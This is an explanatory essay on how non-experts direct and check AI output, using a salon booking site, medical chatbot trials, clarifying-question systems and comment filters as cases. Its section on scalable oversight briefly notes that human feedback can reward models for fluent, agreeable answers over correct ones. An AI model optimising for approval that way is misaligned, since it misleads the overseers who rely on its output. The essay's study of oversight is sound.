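# Can non-experts steer and check AI systems?

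## The overseer's tasks and the skills they call for

Human oversight of an AI system means directing what the system does and judging its output. Much of this work now falls to non-experts, people who lack the knowledge to do the task themselves or to judge it unaided. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the task. A surgeon is a non-expert when she commissions software, and so is a programmer who asks a chatbot about a rash. Research on how well non-experts do this work comes from human-computer interaction, where researchers have worked for about four decades on tools for people who do not program, and from AI safety, where researchers worry about how anyone can supervise a system more capable than they are.

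### A booking site

Suppose the owner of a hair salon wants her customers to book online. Schmalbach (2026), in *Anyone Can Build an App Now*, estimates that a developer with an AI coding tool can now build a salon's booking app over a weekend, with reminder texts and payments. The owner isn't a developer, but she can type requests into a similar tool.

The salon owner begins by stating her goal that customers should be able to pick a stylist, choose a time and leave a deposit. She then adjusts the first version of the site, because a colour takes two hours but the site allows only one, and because the salon is shut on Mondays. Next she has to check the site, perhaps by making a few pretend bookings. She may also have to intervene, for instance when the system is about to send a test message to every customer in her address book. Stating, adjusting and intervening are all forms of steering,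 which means changing what an AI system does before or while it does it. Checking means judging whether the system's output or actions are correct and wanted. The tasks depend on each other. If she never notices that the site charges deposits twice, she has no reason to intervene, and if her goal is as loose as "make it easy to cancel", she has little to check the result against.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which a primary-school teacher who is not a programmer built an app for managing school trips by instructing Google's tool in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the app that she and her colleagues needed without an expert's help. She is also one of the paper's authors, and the app was the culmination of a portfolio of more than twenty pieces she made with Google's AI during an online course. Her success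 is therefore better evidence of what a practised enthusiast can do than of what the salon owner could do on her first evening.

The psychologist Donald Norman described the use of any device as a cycle with much the same parts. According to Michigan Tech's *Norman's Interaction Theory*, a person starts with a vague goal, forms an intent and carries out a sequence of actions. When the system responds, the person perceives its new state, interprets it, compares it with the goal and begins the cycle again. In the mid-1980s, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman described two gulfs in this cycle in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants to do and the actions the system requires. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between the system's state and what the person can make out of it. York University's *Gulf of Execution and Evaluation* gives everyday examples.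 An online shop with a long string of forms has a wide gulf of execution, while one-click ordering has a narrow one. Someone copying many files while watching a spinning hourglass faces a wide gulf of evaluation.

Conversational AI narrows the gulf of execution, since the salon's owner can now type a sentence instead of building a database and a payment system, but it does not close it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still leave out much of what they mean, and that the distance between intention and prompt is now called the gulf of envisioning. The gulf of evaluation has, if anything, widened. The owner could see everything in the salon's paper diary, but the website runs on code that the owner cannot read, and its front page looks the same whether or not the payment code works.

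Oversight is meaningful when it brings the result closer to what the person wants than accepting the system's output would. Even an attentive overseer adds nothing if her corrections do as much harm as good. She has to beat the deference baseline, which is the accuracy she would reach by always accepting the system's answer.

### Kinds of skill, kinds of question

The overseer needs three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the subject in which the result has to be right. In a hair salon, this includes how long a colour takes and how often regulars fail to turn up. The second is technical knowledge of how the software works inside, which includes being able to read code. The third is familiarity with the AI tool, including what it tends to get wrong, how to phrase a request and how to undo a change.

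Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, found a similar division when they analysed more than eight hours of video of people building software by instructing AI. These people drew on programming knowledge, an understanding of AI models and their limits, and the product manager's skill of turning aims into features. Sarkar and Drosos concluded that this way of working redistributes expertise but does not remove the need for it. However, everyone in their sample could program and was performing for an audience, so the videos don't directly show anyone who entirely lacks one of these skills. Many people do lack one, including the readers of *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for doctors who know medicine but little or no code. The guide reports early promise in such doctors' attempts to build health apps, with important caveats.

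The best measurements of which skills matter come from *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026). In the study, 100 students described small web applications to an AI and refined them by trying them out, without ever seeing the code. A human grader scored the features, and the average was about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Success correlated with scores on a computer science test at 0.39 and with scores on an essay at 0.29. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability, these correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.19, and only the one for computer science remained statistically significant. Technical knowledge therefore went with better results even when there was no code to read. The researchers suggest that computer science training may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them the vocabulary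 to describe one. Surprisingly, students who used language models more often did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.26), so frequent use is evidently a poor measure of skill. These correlations don't establish what caused the better results, and every student had taken an introductory computing course, so they knew more about computing than most non-experts do.

Non-experts seem to be aware of the risks of AI-generated code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software with AI-generated code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups agreed that the code can look right and hide deeper faults. Non-developers more often gave up on a fault because they could not understand the code. They were also the only group in which anyone reported never checking code before use, while about 45% of professionals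 said they always check. The answers are self-reports, so real habits may be worse. In a further analysis, hours spent coding without AI predicted how often people checked, but their group did not, which suggests that practice matters more than job title.

How these skills apply depends on which of two kinds of decision the overseer faces. Some decisions are about what the person wants, such as whether a salon's customers can cancel on the morning of the appointment, or whether new clients go to the junior stylist. The owner may not have made up her mind, and she may owe her staff a say, but no programmer knows the answer better than she does. Other decisions are about what is true or what will work, such as whether two customers who press "book" in the same second will both get the same slot. A programmer is far more likely to know that. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal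 and colleagues, lists "plural and contested values" and "expertise-limited verification" as separate bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The distinction matters because more expertise helps only with the second. Many decisions involve both. Whether to store card details depends on how likely a theft is, which is a matter of fact, and on how much risk the owner will accept for convenience, which is up to her.

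### From spreadsheets to vibe coding

People who are not programmers were writing programs long before they had AI to help. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) defines end-user programming as writing a program for one's own use, and the spreadsheet formula is the standard example. A bookkeeper who tells a cell to add up the column above it has written a small program. On the definition Sarkar adopts, this is programming because she is specifying future behaviour instead of only handling the task in front of her, and the formula has to give the right total for next month's figures too. Before spreadsheets, the designers of the language COBOL already had non-professional programmers in mind, but the spreadsheet made programming by non-professionals look achievable. In 1984 the computer scientist Alan Kay took spreadsheets as a strong hint that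 programming by composing text would become obsolete.

Researchers have tried to help such users by teaching them the formal language, by building languages that demand less, and by letting them show what they want by example. Scratch, one of the less demanding languages, uses blocks whose shapes fit together only in permissible ways. In Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature, the user types a few samples of the result and the software works out a formula. Flash Fill was meant to spare people the code, and at first it kept its formulas hidden, but a later version displays some of them so that users can verify and debug them.

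Tool designers describe this trade-off in terms of a tool's threshold and ceiling. *Past, present, and future of user interface software tools* (Myers, Hudson and Pausch, 2000) defines the threshold as how hard a tool is to start using and the ceiling as how much one can do with it after mastering it. Stanford University's *CS147 2009 Tools* (2009) gives the example of three ways to make a web page. A graphical editor is easy to start using but limited in what it can do, JavaScript is hard to start using but can do a lot, and HTML falls somewhere in between.

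Vibe coding, in its strict sense, means making software by describing it in ordinary language and judging it by running it, without reading the code. The name comes from a February 2025 post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who described forgetting that the code existed, accepting every change and pasting error messages back in without comment. Vibe coding promises to be easy to start and to let people build ambitious software. It has made starting easier. Thorgeirsson and his co-authors cite a claim by the head of Replit, a vibe-coding platform, that 75% of its users never write a line of code.

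It is harder to judge how much control prompting can ultimately give. Sarkar's essay gives reasons why a formal language might still offer finer control. A formal language lets a person specify how a task is done as well as what is done, and rule out particular steps, such as looking up private data the task doesn't require. He also suggests that prompting may only seem informal, and that getting good results from a model may still be a craft, practised at a higher level of abstraction. The essay dates from 2023, and some of its examples of failure, such as a query that handled one of two conditions and dropped the other, reflect the models of that time. The point about control is less dated, because however capable the model is, someone still has to tell it which of several good booking sites the owner wants.

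### Scalable oversight

The salon owner is in much the same position as the people whose judgements AI developers use in training. Developers shape a language model partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and training then pushes the model towards answers like the ones they preferred. This works as long as the annotators can tell good answers from bad ones. When a task is too hard for them to judge, they can mark only what looks better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) rejects direct training on human feedback for hard-to-supervise research tasks because approval does not indicate correctness. The annotators' errors are also unlikely to cancel out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less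 sceptical, so feedback from such users may reward a model for putting them at ease.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at the task. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), most of this work builds on the idea that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. This can be true for one feature of a program but not for another. The owner of the booking site could not have written the calendar, but she can easily see that Mondays are greyed out. She will probably miss the fault in how the site handles simultaneous bookings, because a few trial runs by one person are unlikely to trigger it.

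### The argument against fine control

It might seem that better controls would solve the owner's problem. There is a simple argument that they cannot:

1. Finer control over a system means making finer distinctions among the things it might do.
2. Making those distinctions well takes knowledge of the subject they concern.
3. Non-experts lack that knowledge.
4. So a non-expert's control is either coarse or uninformed.

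Image generation shows how control depends on being able to make distinctions. In *PromptPaint*, which presents a tool for mixing prompts the way a painter mixes colours, Chung and Adar (2023) ask how anyone would use words to get an image with a "flatness" of 60%. A slider would do it, but only for someone who knows what flatness is and can tell 60% from 50%. With pictures, looking may be enough to tell. Suppose the salon owner has a setting for how many minutes the site holds a slot while a customer pays. She can leave it alone, which keeps her control coarse, or cut it from ten to two without knowing how long a bank's security check takes, which makes her control uninformed. Choosing well requires knowledge of online payment, which her hairdressing experience does not give her.

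The argument for expert knowledge applies to questions about what is true or what will work, but is weaker for questions about what the owner wants. Deciding whether a cancellation requires 24 or 48 hours' notice also calls for a fine distinction, and she can draw it better than any engineer. A person who could never have specified the right answer may also recognise it when she sees two candidates side by side. If she lacks the knowledge a task requires, she may be able to learn it or get help from others.

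Each of these gaps suggests a remedy. Better elicitation would ask her questions she can answer, such as how she feels about a lost booking, and leave software to work out the minutes. Checking would be easier if she saw something she can judge instead of code, such as a worked example of two customers and one chair. Other AI models could supply the missing knowledge by criticising or explaining the site, though she would need some reason to trust them. She could also refer the decision to an expert, but that concedes that a non-expert can't make that decision, and she would still have to recognise when she is out of her depth, which is harder than it first appears.

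## Telling the system what you want

The salon owner's first request, "Build me a booking site where customers can cancel easily", is reasonable but leaves out most of what a builder would need, including a deadline for cancelling and a rule for the deposit. She knows some of the missing answers but didn't think to write them down. She hasn't decided others yet, or hasn't realised that anyone has to decide them.

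### The gulf of envisioning

In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) call the gap between intention and prompt the "gulf of envisioning." Starting from Norman's cycle, they observe that interface researchers mostly took for granted how people form intentions. That did little harm with word processors, since the designer of a "Bold" button hardly needs to know why someone clicks it, but it matters more with a language model, where the intention is nearly all that the person supplies.

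Their running example is a retirement toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce a toast, though probably a bland one. In a better request, the speaker explains that Taylor is their best friend, sets a length of about five minutes, and asks for a humorous twist and a mention of golf. Writing that request takes a good part of the planning needed to write the toast itself.

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps. The capability gap is the difficulty of working out what a task involves in enough detail for the model to do it. Someone who wants a two-page text cut to one page may not have thought about which points to keep. Familiarity with the task doesn't always help, because people struggle to list the steps of things they do automatically, such as making a sandwich. The salon's receptionist may let a regular client with a sick child cancel an hour beforehand without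 ever having put that into a rule.

The instruction gap is the difficulty of wording a request so that the model interprets it as the person intended. A business owner who asks for appointments to be "easy to cancel" may want a link in the reminder text, but get a button that works until the minute the appointment starts.

The intentionality gap appears when the result arrives. People who plan a task themselves develop an idea of what a good result would contain. A person who states only a goal skips that planning, so she has no standard of her own for judging the output. She may then rely too much on the model, or fixate on its first version and polish it instead of considering alternatives.

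Better phrasing can close only the instruction gap. To close the other two, the owner needs something that makes her think about late cancellations before she sees a finished page. How often each gap spoils a result is unknown. Subramonyam and colleagues built their account from research on writing and problem-solving and applied it to three existing interfaces, but they didn't measure how often the gaps cause problems.

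### What has changed since 2023

Early research on non-experts' prompts dealt largely with wording. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI expertise try to design a chatbot by writing instructions for it. Participants tried prompts as they thought of them, without testing systematically. They drew broad conclusions from single successes and failures and expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would.

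That last expectation is much less of a mistake now, because models have become far better at following ordinary instructions. Wording still has some effect. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting research, notes that a slight rephrasing may change the answer, and describes prompting as a skilled process that can trouble even experienced users. There is little reason to expect newer models to stop people generalising from one trial, since that habit doesn't depend on the model. An owner who sees one cancellation go through may still conclude that cancellations work. Sometimes the person never gives the instruction at all, and a model's skill at following instructions can't make up for that.

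### The Oxford medical trial

The most detailed evidence on what goes missing comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, asking them to treat the symptoms as their own. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out at the cinema. Participants chose a next step on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to it. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

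The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios and asked the questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in less than 44.2%. The control group did as well on the next step and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. For this task, the public would have done slightly better with a search engine than with a chatbot.

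The conversations show roughly where the models' knowledge was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. On average, that is about 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. This split is approximate, because a participant might ask what to do without asking what was wrong, which would make the model less likely to name a condition.

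Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to see what people had left out. In 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, although the written scenario included all of this. But the scenarios also contained irrelevant details, as real life does, so participants had to judge which symptoms were worth mentioning, a judgement that a doctor doesn't leave to the patient.

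Two participants with the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed the exchanges. One participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to go to the emergency room. The other described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but did not mention that the headache came on suddenly. The model said it could be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark room. Bean told the newspaper that very small words make very big differences. "Suddenly" matters to a doctor because sudden onset is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, which the scenario described. The second participant had no way of knowing that this detail was important. The model was partly to blame, since a severe headache with a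 stiff neck was reason enough to ask how it began.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was barely better than the list they chose from. An answer counted as correct if it included one right condition, so a participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been right about twice as often. By that measure, participants fell well short of the deference baseline.

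The models made the choice unnecessarily hard. In two of the 30 transcripts, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Another model recommended part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Some people still coped well. One participant, whose scenario described kidney-stone pain, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

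### Models that ask first

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now far behind the best. Newer models have more medical knowledge. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 and two other models answered many patient-style questions about breathing problems accurately and safely, although all three sometimes understated the urgency. But the models' lack of medical knowledge didn't hold people back in the Oxford trial. A better test of progress is whether newer models get people to supply the facts they leave out.

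Having the system ask questions does seem to help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot for checking symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information, using either the questions doctors learn to ask or questions the model chose itself. A result counted as accurate if the model's five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a clinician. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. Accuracy was 77.5% with the doctors' questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the model could apparently run the interview without a doctor's checklist.

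Unlike the Oxford participants, the people in this large study had real symptoms. However, its baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also no longer a new model, and Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users concluded from them. The result is therefore evidence about the information people fail to give, but not about their trouble choosing among the answers.

Without an instruction to ask questions first, more recent models still tend to give advice before asking any. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted patients who opened with vague messages. One patient reported vomiting and guessed at food poisoning, and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose, a combination that can be an emergency. In 9 of 12 runs, the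 model recommended self-care in its first reply. With a short added instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the 12.

The instruction was in ordinary English, contained no medical facts about the cases, and worked on all three models. That would have surprised the people studied in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*. Even with the instruction, the models did not ask about everything that mattered. Only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting patient.

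Scripted patients are also a doubtful substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues reran their trial with a language model playing the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the humans did. The simulated participants' scores were at best weakly related to human scores on the same scenarios.

### A tree of small decisions

A doctor can work from a standard list of questions about a headache, but no such list covers every website someone might want, so a system that interviews the salon owner has to come up with its questions as it goes. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. It turns a one-sentence request into a product requirements document, a description of what the software should do that developers can build from.

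The system begins by breaking the request into a tree of topics. The five main branches are the sections of the document: product overview, core functions, business rules, user experience and "non-functional requirements" such as speed and security. Each branch divides into smaller topics until they are narrow enough to discuss. The system takes these one at a time, finishing each branch before starting the next.

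On each topic, the system asks closed questions. The user picks from a few options or ranks them, and rates her confidence from 0 to 1. She can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". "Don't care" means the question lies outside her concerns, so the system should skip it or try another angle. "Don't know" means she doesn't understand the question well enough to answer, so the system should explain it in simpler terms. The distinction is useful because a user facing a blank text box would write nothing in either case.

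When a topic is finished, the system writes a short summary of what the user wants and adds it to the summaries from earlier topics. It then uses all the summaries to revise the rest of the tree, and may add, remove or reword topics. After the last topic, a model instructed not to introduce new features writes the document from the summaries.

For the booking site, one path might run from "business rules" to "cancellations". The system asks the owner what matters most when a customer cancels late: refilling the slot, keeping the customer's goodwill or recovering the lost income. She ranks goodwill first, with a confidence of 0.9. Asked how late a customer may cancel for free, she picks 24 hours. The system then asks whether the site should process refunds synchronously, and she answers "don't know". So it asks instead whether a customer whose bank is slow to confirm a refund should see a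 message that the money is on its way or wait for the confirmation. She picks the message. She doesn't care whether the cancellation page has its own web address, so the system drops that question.

Her preference for goodwill now affects topics she hasn't reached. The system might replace a planned topic on penalties for missed appointments with one on a waiting list, which would fill empty slots without annoying anybody. She only has to recognise that she wants a waiting list, rather than think of it herself.

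Zhou and colleagues measured success by comparing the finished document, D, with a list R of the separate requirements that make up what the user really wanted:

Alignment score(D) = (1 / |R|) × Σ 𝟙[D satisfies rᵢ]

The term in brackets is 1 for each requirement rᵢ that the document satisfies and 0 for each that it misses, and |R| is the number of requirements. Suppose the owner had five requirements for the cancellation rules and the document satisfies four. It leaves out that regulars never pay a deposit, because no question covered it. The score for that branch is 4/5, or 0.8. Every requirement has the same weight, so a missing payment method lowers the score no more than a missing colour scheme does.

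### How much the questions helped

Zhou and colleagues report that the method improved alignment by up to 54%. They tested it on 37 website requests and compared it with two alternatives. In one, a coding tool wrote the document straight from the opening request. In the other, the user and the model talked freely before the model wrote it.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions | Gain over the coding tool |
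|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 19% |

The 54% gain is the rise with Gemini from 0.359, the lowest score in the table, to 0.554. The gain over Google's own coding tool, which asked no questions, was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole questionnaire raised the score only from 0.597 to 0.618. The 54% also depends on the averaging method, since giving the document's five sections equal weight changes the same two Gemini scores to 0.403 and 0.528, a gain of 31%.

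Free conversation did worse than no conversation with two of the three models, so talking to the user is evidently not enough. In a separate comparison on the core functions, closed questions alone raised the score by 4.7%, while a version that carried preferences through the tree raised it by 11.7%. Remembering earlier answers seems to matter at least as much as making each question easy to answer.

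Claude Code, one of the coding tools, satisfied about 60% of the requirements from only a short request. Zhou and colleagues had language models write the target documents from descriptions of real websites, and a strong model can probably guess much of what a typical recipe or news site contains. It is less likely to guess what is peculiar to one salon, so questions ought to be most valuable there.

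Most of this evidence doesn't involve human users. Zhou and colleagues used sandwiching, an experimental design in which a non-expert supervises a capable model and an expert scores the result, but in the main test language models played both human roles. The simulated user agreed with human annotators 67.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. That is respectable for single answers to closed questions, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model can simulate a whole session, in which a real person may get bored or change her mind. The Oxford trial also gives reason not to rely too heavily on simulated users.

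The full process was tested with only one person, a hired non-expert, on ten cases. The scores rose as the questioning went on, and the participant reported that the method allowed detailed control. However, in one published exchange, about a tool for monitoring website speed, the participant took the recommended option on two of the system's three questions. That may be sensible for someone who doesn't know the answer, but it lets the model make the decision.

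The simulated users and the hired one also worked from requirements that somebody had already written. The experiment therefore tested whether closed questions can extract a known intention, which is the instruction gap. The salon owner's intention is only partly formed, and the experiment did not test whether the questions would help her form a good one or nudge her towards whatever the options include.

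Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to ask questions, using only a simulated user's reactions as the reward. The model lost points each time the user answered "don't care". Non-experts can reliably say whether they care about a question, even though they can't reliably judge finished code. The average alignment score rose from 0.527 to 0.536, so the idea works, though the effect is small. A model could also reduce "don't care" answers by avoiding dull questions that the owner ought to face, such as how long to keep customers' phone numbers.

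The method's main strength is that each answer shapes the later questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can also make an early misunderstanding grow, and the system may settle firmly on the wrong goal. If the owner takes "deposit" to mean payment in full, the topics on refunds, reminders and no-shows will all build on the mistake, and her later answers will look consistent with it. Zhou and colleagues also say the method is not for safety-critical uses, which need expert oversight and stronger guarantees.

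### Gaps in a safety rule

An ordinary request to a home automation system can affect people's safety. Andrao, Morra and Schiavo, in *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?*, showed 14 people with intellectual disabilities videos of smart-home scenes and asked them for instructions that would make the home behave that way. ChatGPT-4o then turned 56 of the resulting rules into pseudo-code, an outline of a program. Nineteen of the outlines, or about 34%, contained errors that would have stopped them working properly in a real home.

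Six of the model's outlines were dangerous. One participant wrote that the system has to give a warning if the house is on fire. The model's outline included the warning, but also included opening the windows and unlocking the doors, which could help a fire spread. Another participant wrote a rule to wait while someone is in the bathroom, and the model produced an outline that could have locked a person in.

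The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these participants' rules were any more ambiguous than other people's. The model was also old, and the researchers' prompt restricted its output to code without comments, which ruled out clarifying questions. The model had to fill in whatever a request left open. A person who can't read code would find out how it had done so only when the smoke alarm went off, unless someone found another way to show her beforehand.

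## Choosing and using the controls

Even if the salon owner states her goal well, the first version of her site will need changes, and she has to choose how to make them. She might move a slider, give examples, write a rule or describe what she wants in a sentence. These controls differ in what they can express and how much effort they take. Content filters, which decide which comments appear on a page, are useful for comparing these controls because researchers have had the same people build a filter in several ways.

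### From a slider to a regular expression

Suppose the salon's site lets visitors comment on photos of haircuts. Most comments are friendly, but some insult the stylists and a few advertise a rival salon.

The easiest control to learn is a toxicity slider. A ready-made model gives each comment a score, say from 0 to 1, and the site removes comments that score above the cut-off set by the slider. Moving the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 removes more insults, but also more harmless comments. The scores still follow somebody else's definition of toxicity. The owner may want to keep "bloody gorgeous" and remove a politely worded remark about a stylist's weight. If the model gives the swearing the higher score, no slider position will do both. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, note that such sliders fail people who define a concept differently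 from the platform, or who want to filter something the platform has no slider for.

She could instead label example comments "keep" or "remove" until a program learns the pattern. She doesn't have to describe the pattern, but she can't easily see what the program has learned. If every comment she removes happens to mention Saturday, the program may start removing comments just because they mention Saturday.

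Written rules are easier to inspect. The simplest is a list of banned words. AutoMod, the most widely used moderation tool on Reddit, supports more complex rules. Volunteer moderators can match comments that include, exclude or start with particular phrases, combine as many of these conditions as they like, and have the tool approve or remove the matching comments.

To use AutoMod fully, she also has to know regular expressions, a notation for patterns of characters. The expression `id[i1]+ot+s?` matches "idiot", "idiots", "id1ot" and "idiiiott". The plus signs allow repeated letters, and the question mark makes the final "s" optional. If she deletes the question mark, the rule catches only plurals and misses "idiot". The shorter expression is still valid, so she gets no error message. Controls written in formal logic require even more precision.

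She can write a prompt such as "Remove comments that insult the staff, but keep complaints about the haircut." A language model can apply this to insults she has never thought of. But she can't see how it distinguishes an insult from a complaint, and may find out only when an angry customer asks why a review was removed.

Finally, she could change the system's detailed parameters, the numbers that control how it behaves. A filter might have separate cut-offs for threats, insults and advertising, and a setting for how much of the surrounding conversation the model reads. Image and animation software can have hundreds of such settings.

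| Control | What the user supplies | What it expresses well | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | A position on a ready-made scale | How strict to be | Agreement with the platform's definition |
| Labelled examples | "Keep" or "remove" for each comment | Preferences that are hard to put into words | Patience, consistency and enough relevant comments |
| Written rules | Words, phrases and conditions | Exact names, topics and events | Foresight about wording and, for AutoMod's full power, regular expressions |
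| Prompt | A description in ordinary language | General preferences that depend on meaning | A clear idea of what to remove, and words for it |
| Detailed parameters | Values for the system's own settings | Anything the system can do | Knowledge of what each setting does and how the settings interact |

### Three ways to build one filter

Wang's team compared examples, rules and prompts in an experiment with 37 people who had no programming experience, most of them undergraduates at two American universities. Participants imagined that their own videos about gun control had gone viral and attracted many comments. The researchers took real comments from three videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news channel, and chose them so that an automatic measure rated about half as toxic.

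Each participant first labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove" according to personal taste, and on average wanted to remove 35. The study judged each participant's filters against these labels, so it measured how well people could get a filter to match their own preferences. Those preferences varied a good deal. On half of the comments, the majority view had no more than 75% support.

Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order, not counting time spent waiting for the computer:

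- In the labelling system, they marked more comments, and the program kept choosing the ones it was least sure about for them to mark next.
- In the rule system, a simplified AutoMod without regular expressions, each rule had up to two lists of phrases that a comment must include and one list of exceptions. The software suggested similar phrases and could catch variant spellings.
- In the prompt system, they described unwanted comments in ordinary English, with examples if they wished, and GPT-4 did the sorting.

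The researchers saved a copy of each filter every 30 seconds and scored it on two main measures:

Precision = unwanted comments removed / all comments removed

Recall = unwanted comments removed / all unwanted comments

Suppose a participant wants to remove 35 of the 100 comments. Her filter removes 30, of which 21 are among the 35. Its precision is 21/30, or 0.70, and its recall is 21/35, or 0.60. She has lost nine comments she wanted to keep, and 14 unwanted ones are still on the page. A filter can score high on one measure and low on the other. One that removes every comment has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.35. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.65 for her filter.

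Prompts produced the best filters by this combined score, 0.11 higher than rules and 0.14 higher than labels. Nearly all the advantage came from recall, which was 0.23 higher than with rules and 0.21 higher than with labels. Precision was about the same for prompts and rules. Rules were 0.10 more precise than labels, but the difference in precision between prompts and labels was not statistically significant.

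Prompts had higher recall because a language model can generalise from a description. One participant said that a rule against 1,000 unwanted words would have to list all 1,000, whereas a prompt needed only ten examples. Some subjects can't be captured by a list of words. Participants could easily list swear words, but they struggled to think of words that mark a comment as violent, and many of those they thought of also have innocent uses.

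The prompt filters had higher recall, but they also removed more comments that participants wanted to keep, which the F1 score only partly reflects. The three systems did not differ significantly in accuracy, the share of all comments that a filter sorts correctly. With 35 unwanted comments in every 100, a gain of 0.23 in recall means removing about eight more of them. For accuracy to stay the same, the prompt filters must also have removed roughly eight more wanted comments. Whether this is acceptable is a matter of taste. One participant thought that seeing unwanted content was far worse than missing an extra post. Another feared ending up in an echo chamber and preferred to keep seeing some frustrating comments.

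### Why the prompts stopped improving

On average, the prompt filters reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes. Their recall took about seven minutes to reach 95% of its peak. Their precision rose slightly for two minutes, fell back and then levelled off. The rule filters' recall started much lower and kept rising for the full 15 minutes, but their precision didn't improve either.

Part of the reason is that participants tended to add new categories of comment to remove instead of narrowing the ones they had, because narrowing was harder. A new category can raise recall, but the old categories still catch the same harmless comments. To prevent that, a participant had to explain, for example, how a threat differs from a comment that merely uses the word "shoot", and then get the model to apply the same distinction.

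The model's mistakes also gave participants few clues about how to fix their prompts. One person's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the person could only guess that something in their prompt about harmful descriptions had caused it. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let it through. When descriptions failed, many participants made their prompts more like the other two systems. Some wrote lists of banned words, hoping that the model would catch misspellings without generalising any further. Others pasted in examples, and four people used more than five examples.

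This is surprising because the task was entirely about which comments each participant disliked, and nobody knew that better than the participant. A lack of subject knowledge therefore can't explain why the filters stopped improving. Participants could recognise an unwanted comment but often couldn't describe what made it unwanted, or couldn't describe it in a way the model followed.

A newer model would probably do better on the second problem. The experiment used a preview version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and the researchers sent it ten comments per request for speed. The model also had no information about the videos, so it could not reliably tell which comments were off topic. The labelling system used a simple statistical classifier, and a current language model might learn more from the same labels. The results therefore compare three complete systems of their time, not just three ways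 of giving instructions. Participants' inconsistency may also have limited the scores, since no filter can perfectly match someone who would sort the same comment differently on a second reading.

Although prompts scored best, participants did not clearly prefer them. When Wang and colleagues asked everyone to rank the systems for real use, the rankings did not differ significantly. The preferences depended mainly on what people wanted to filter and how clearly they could say it:

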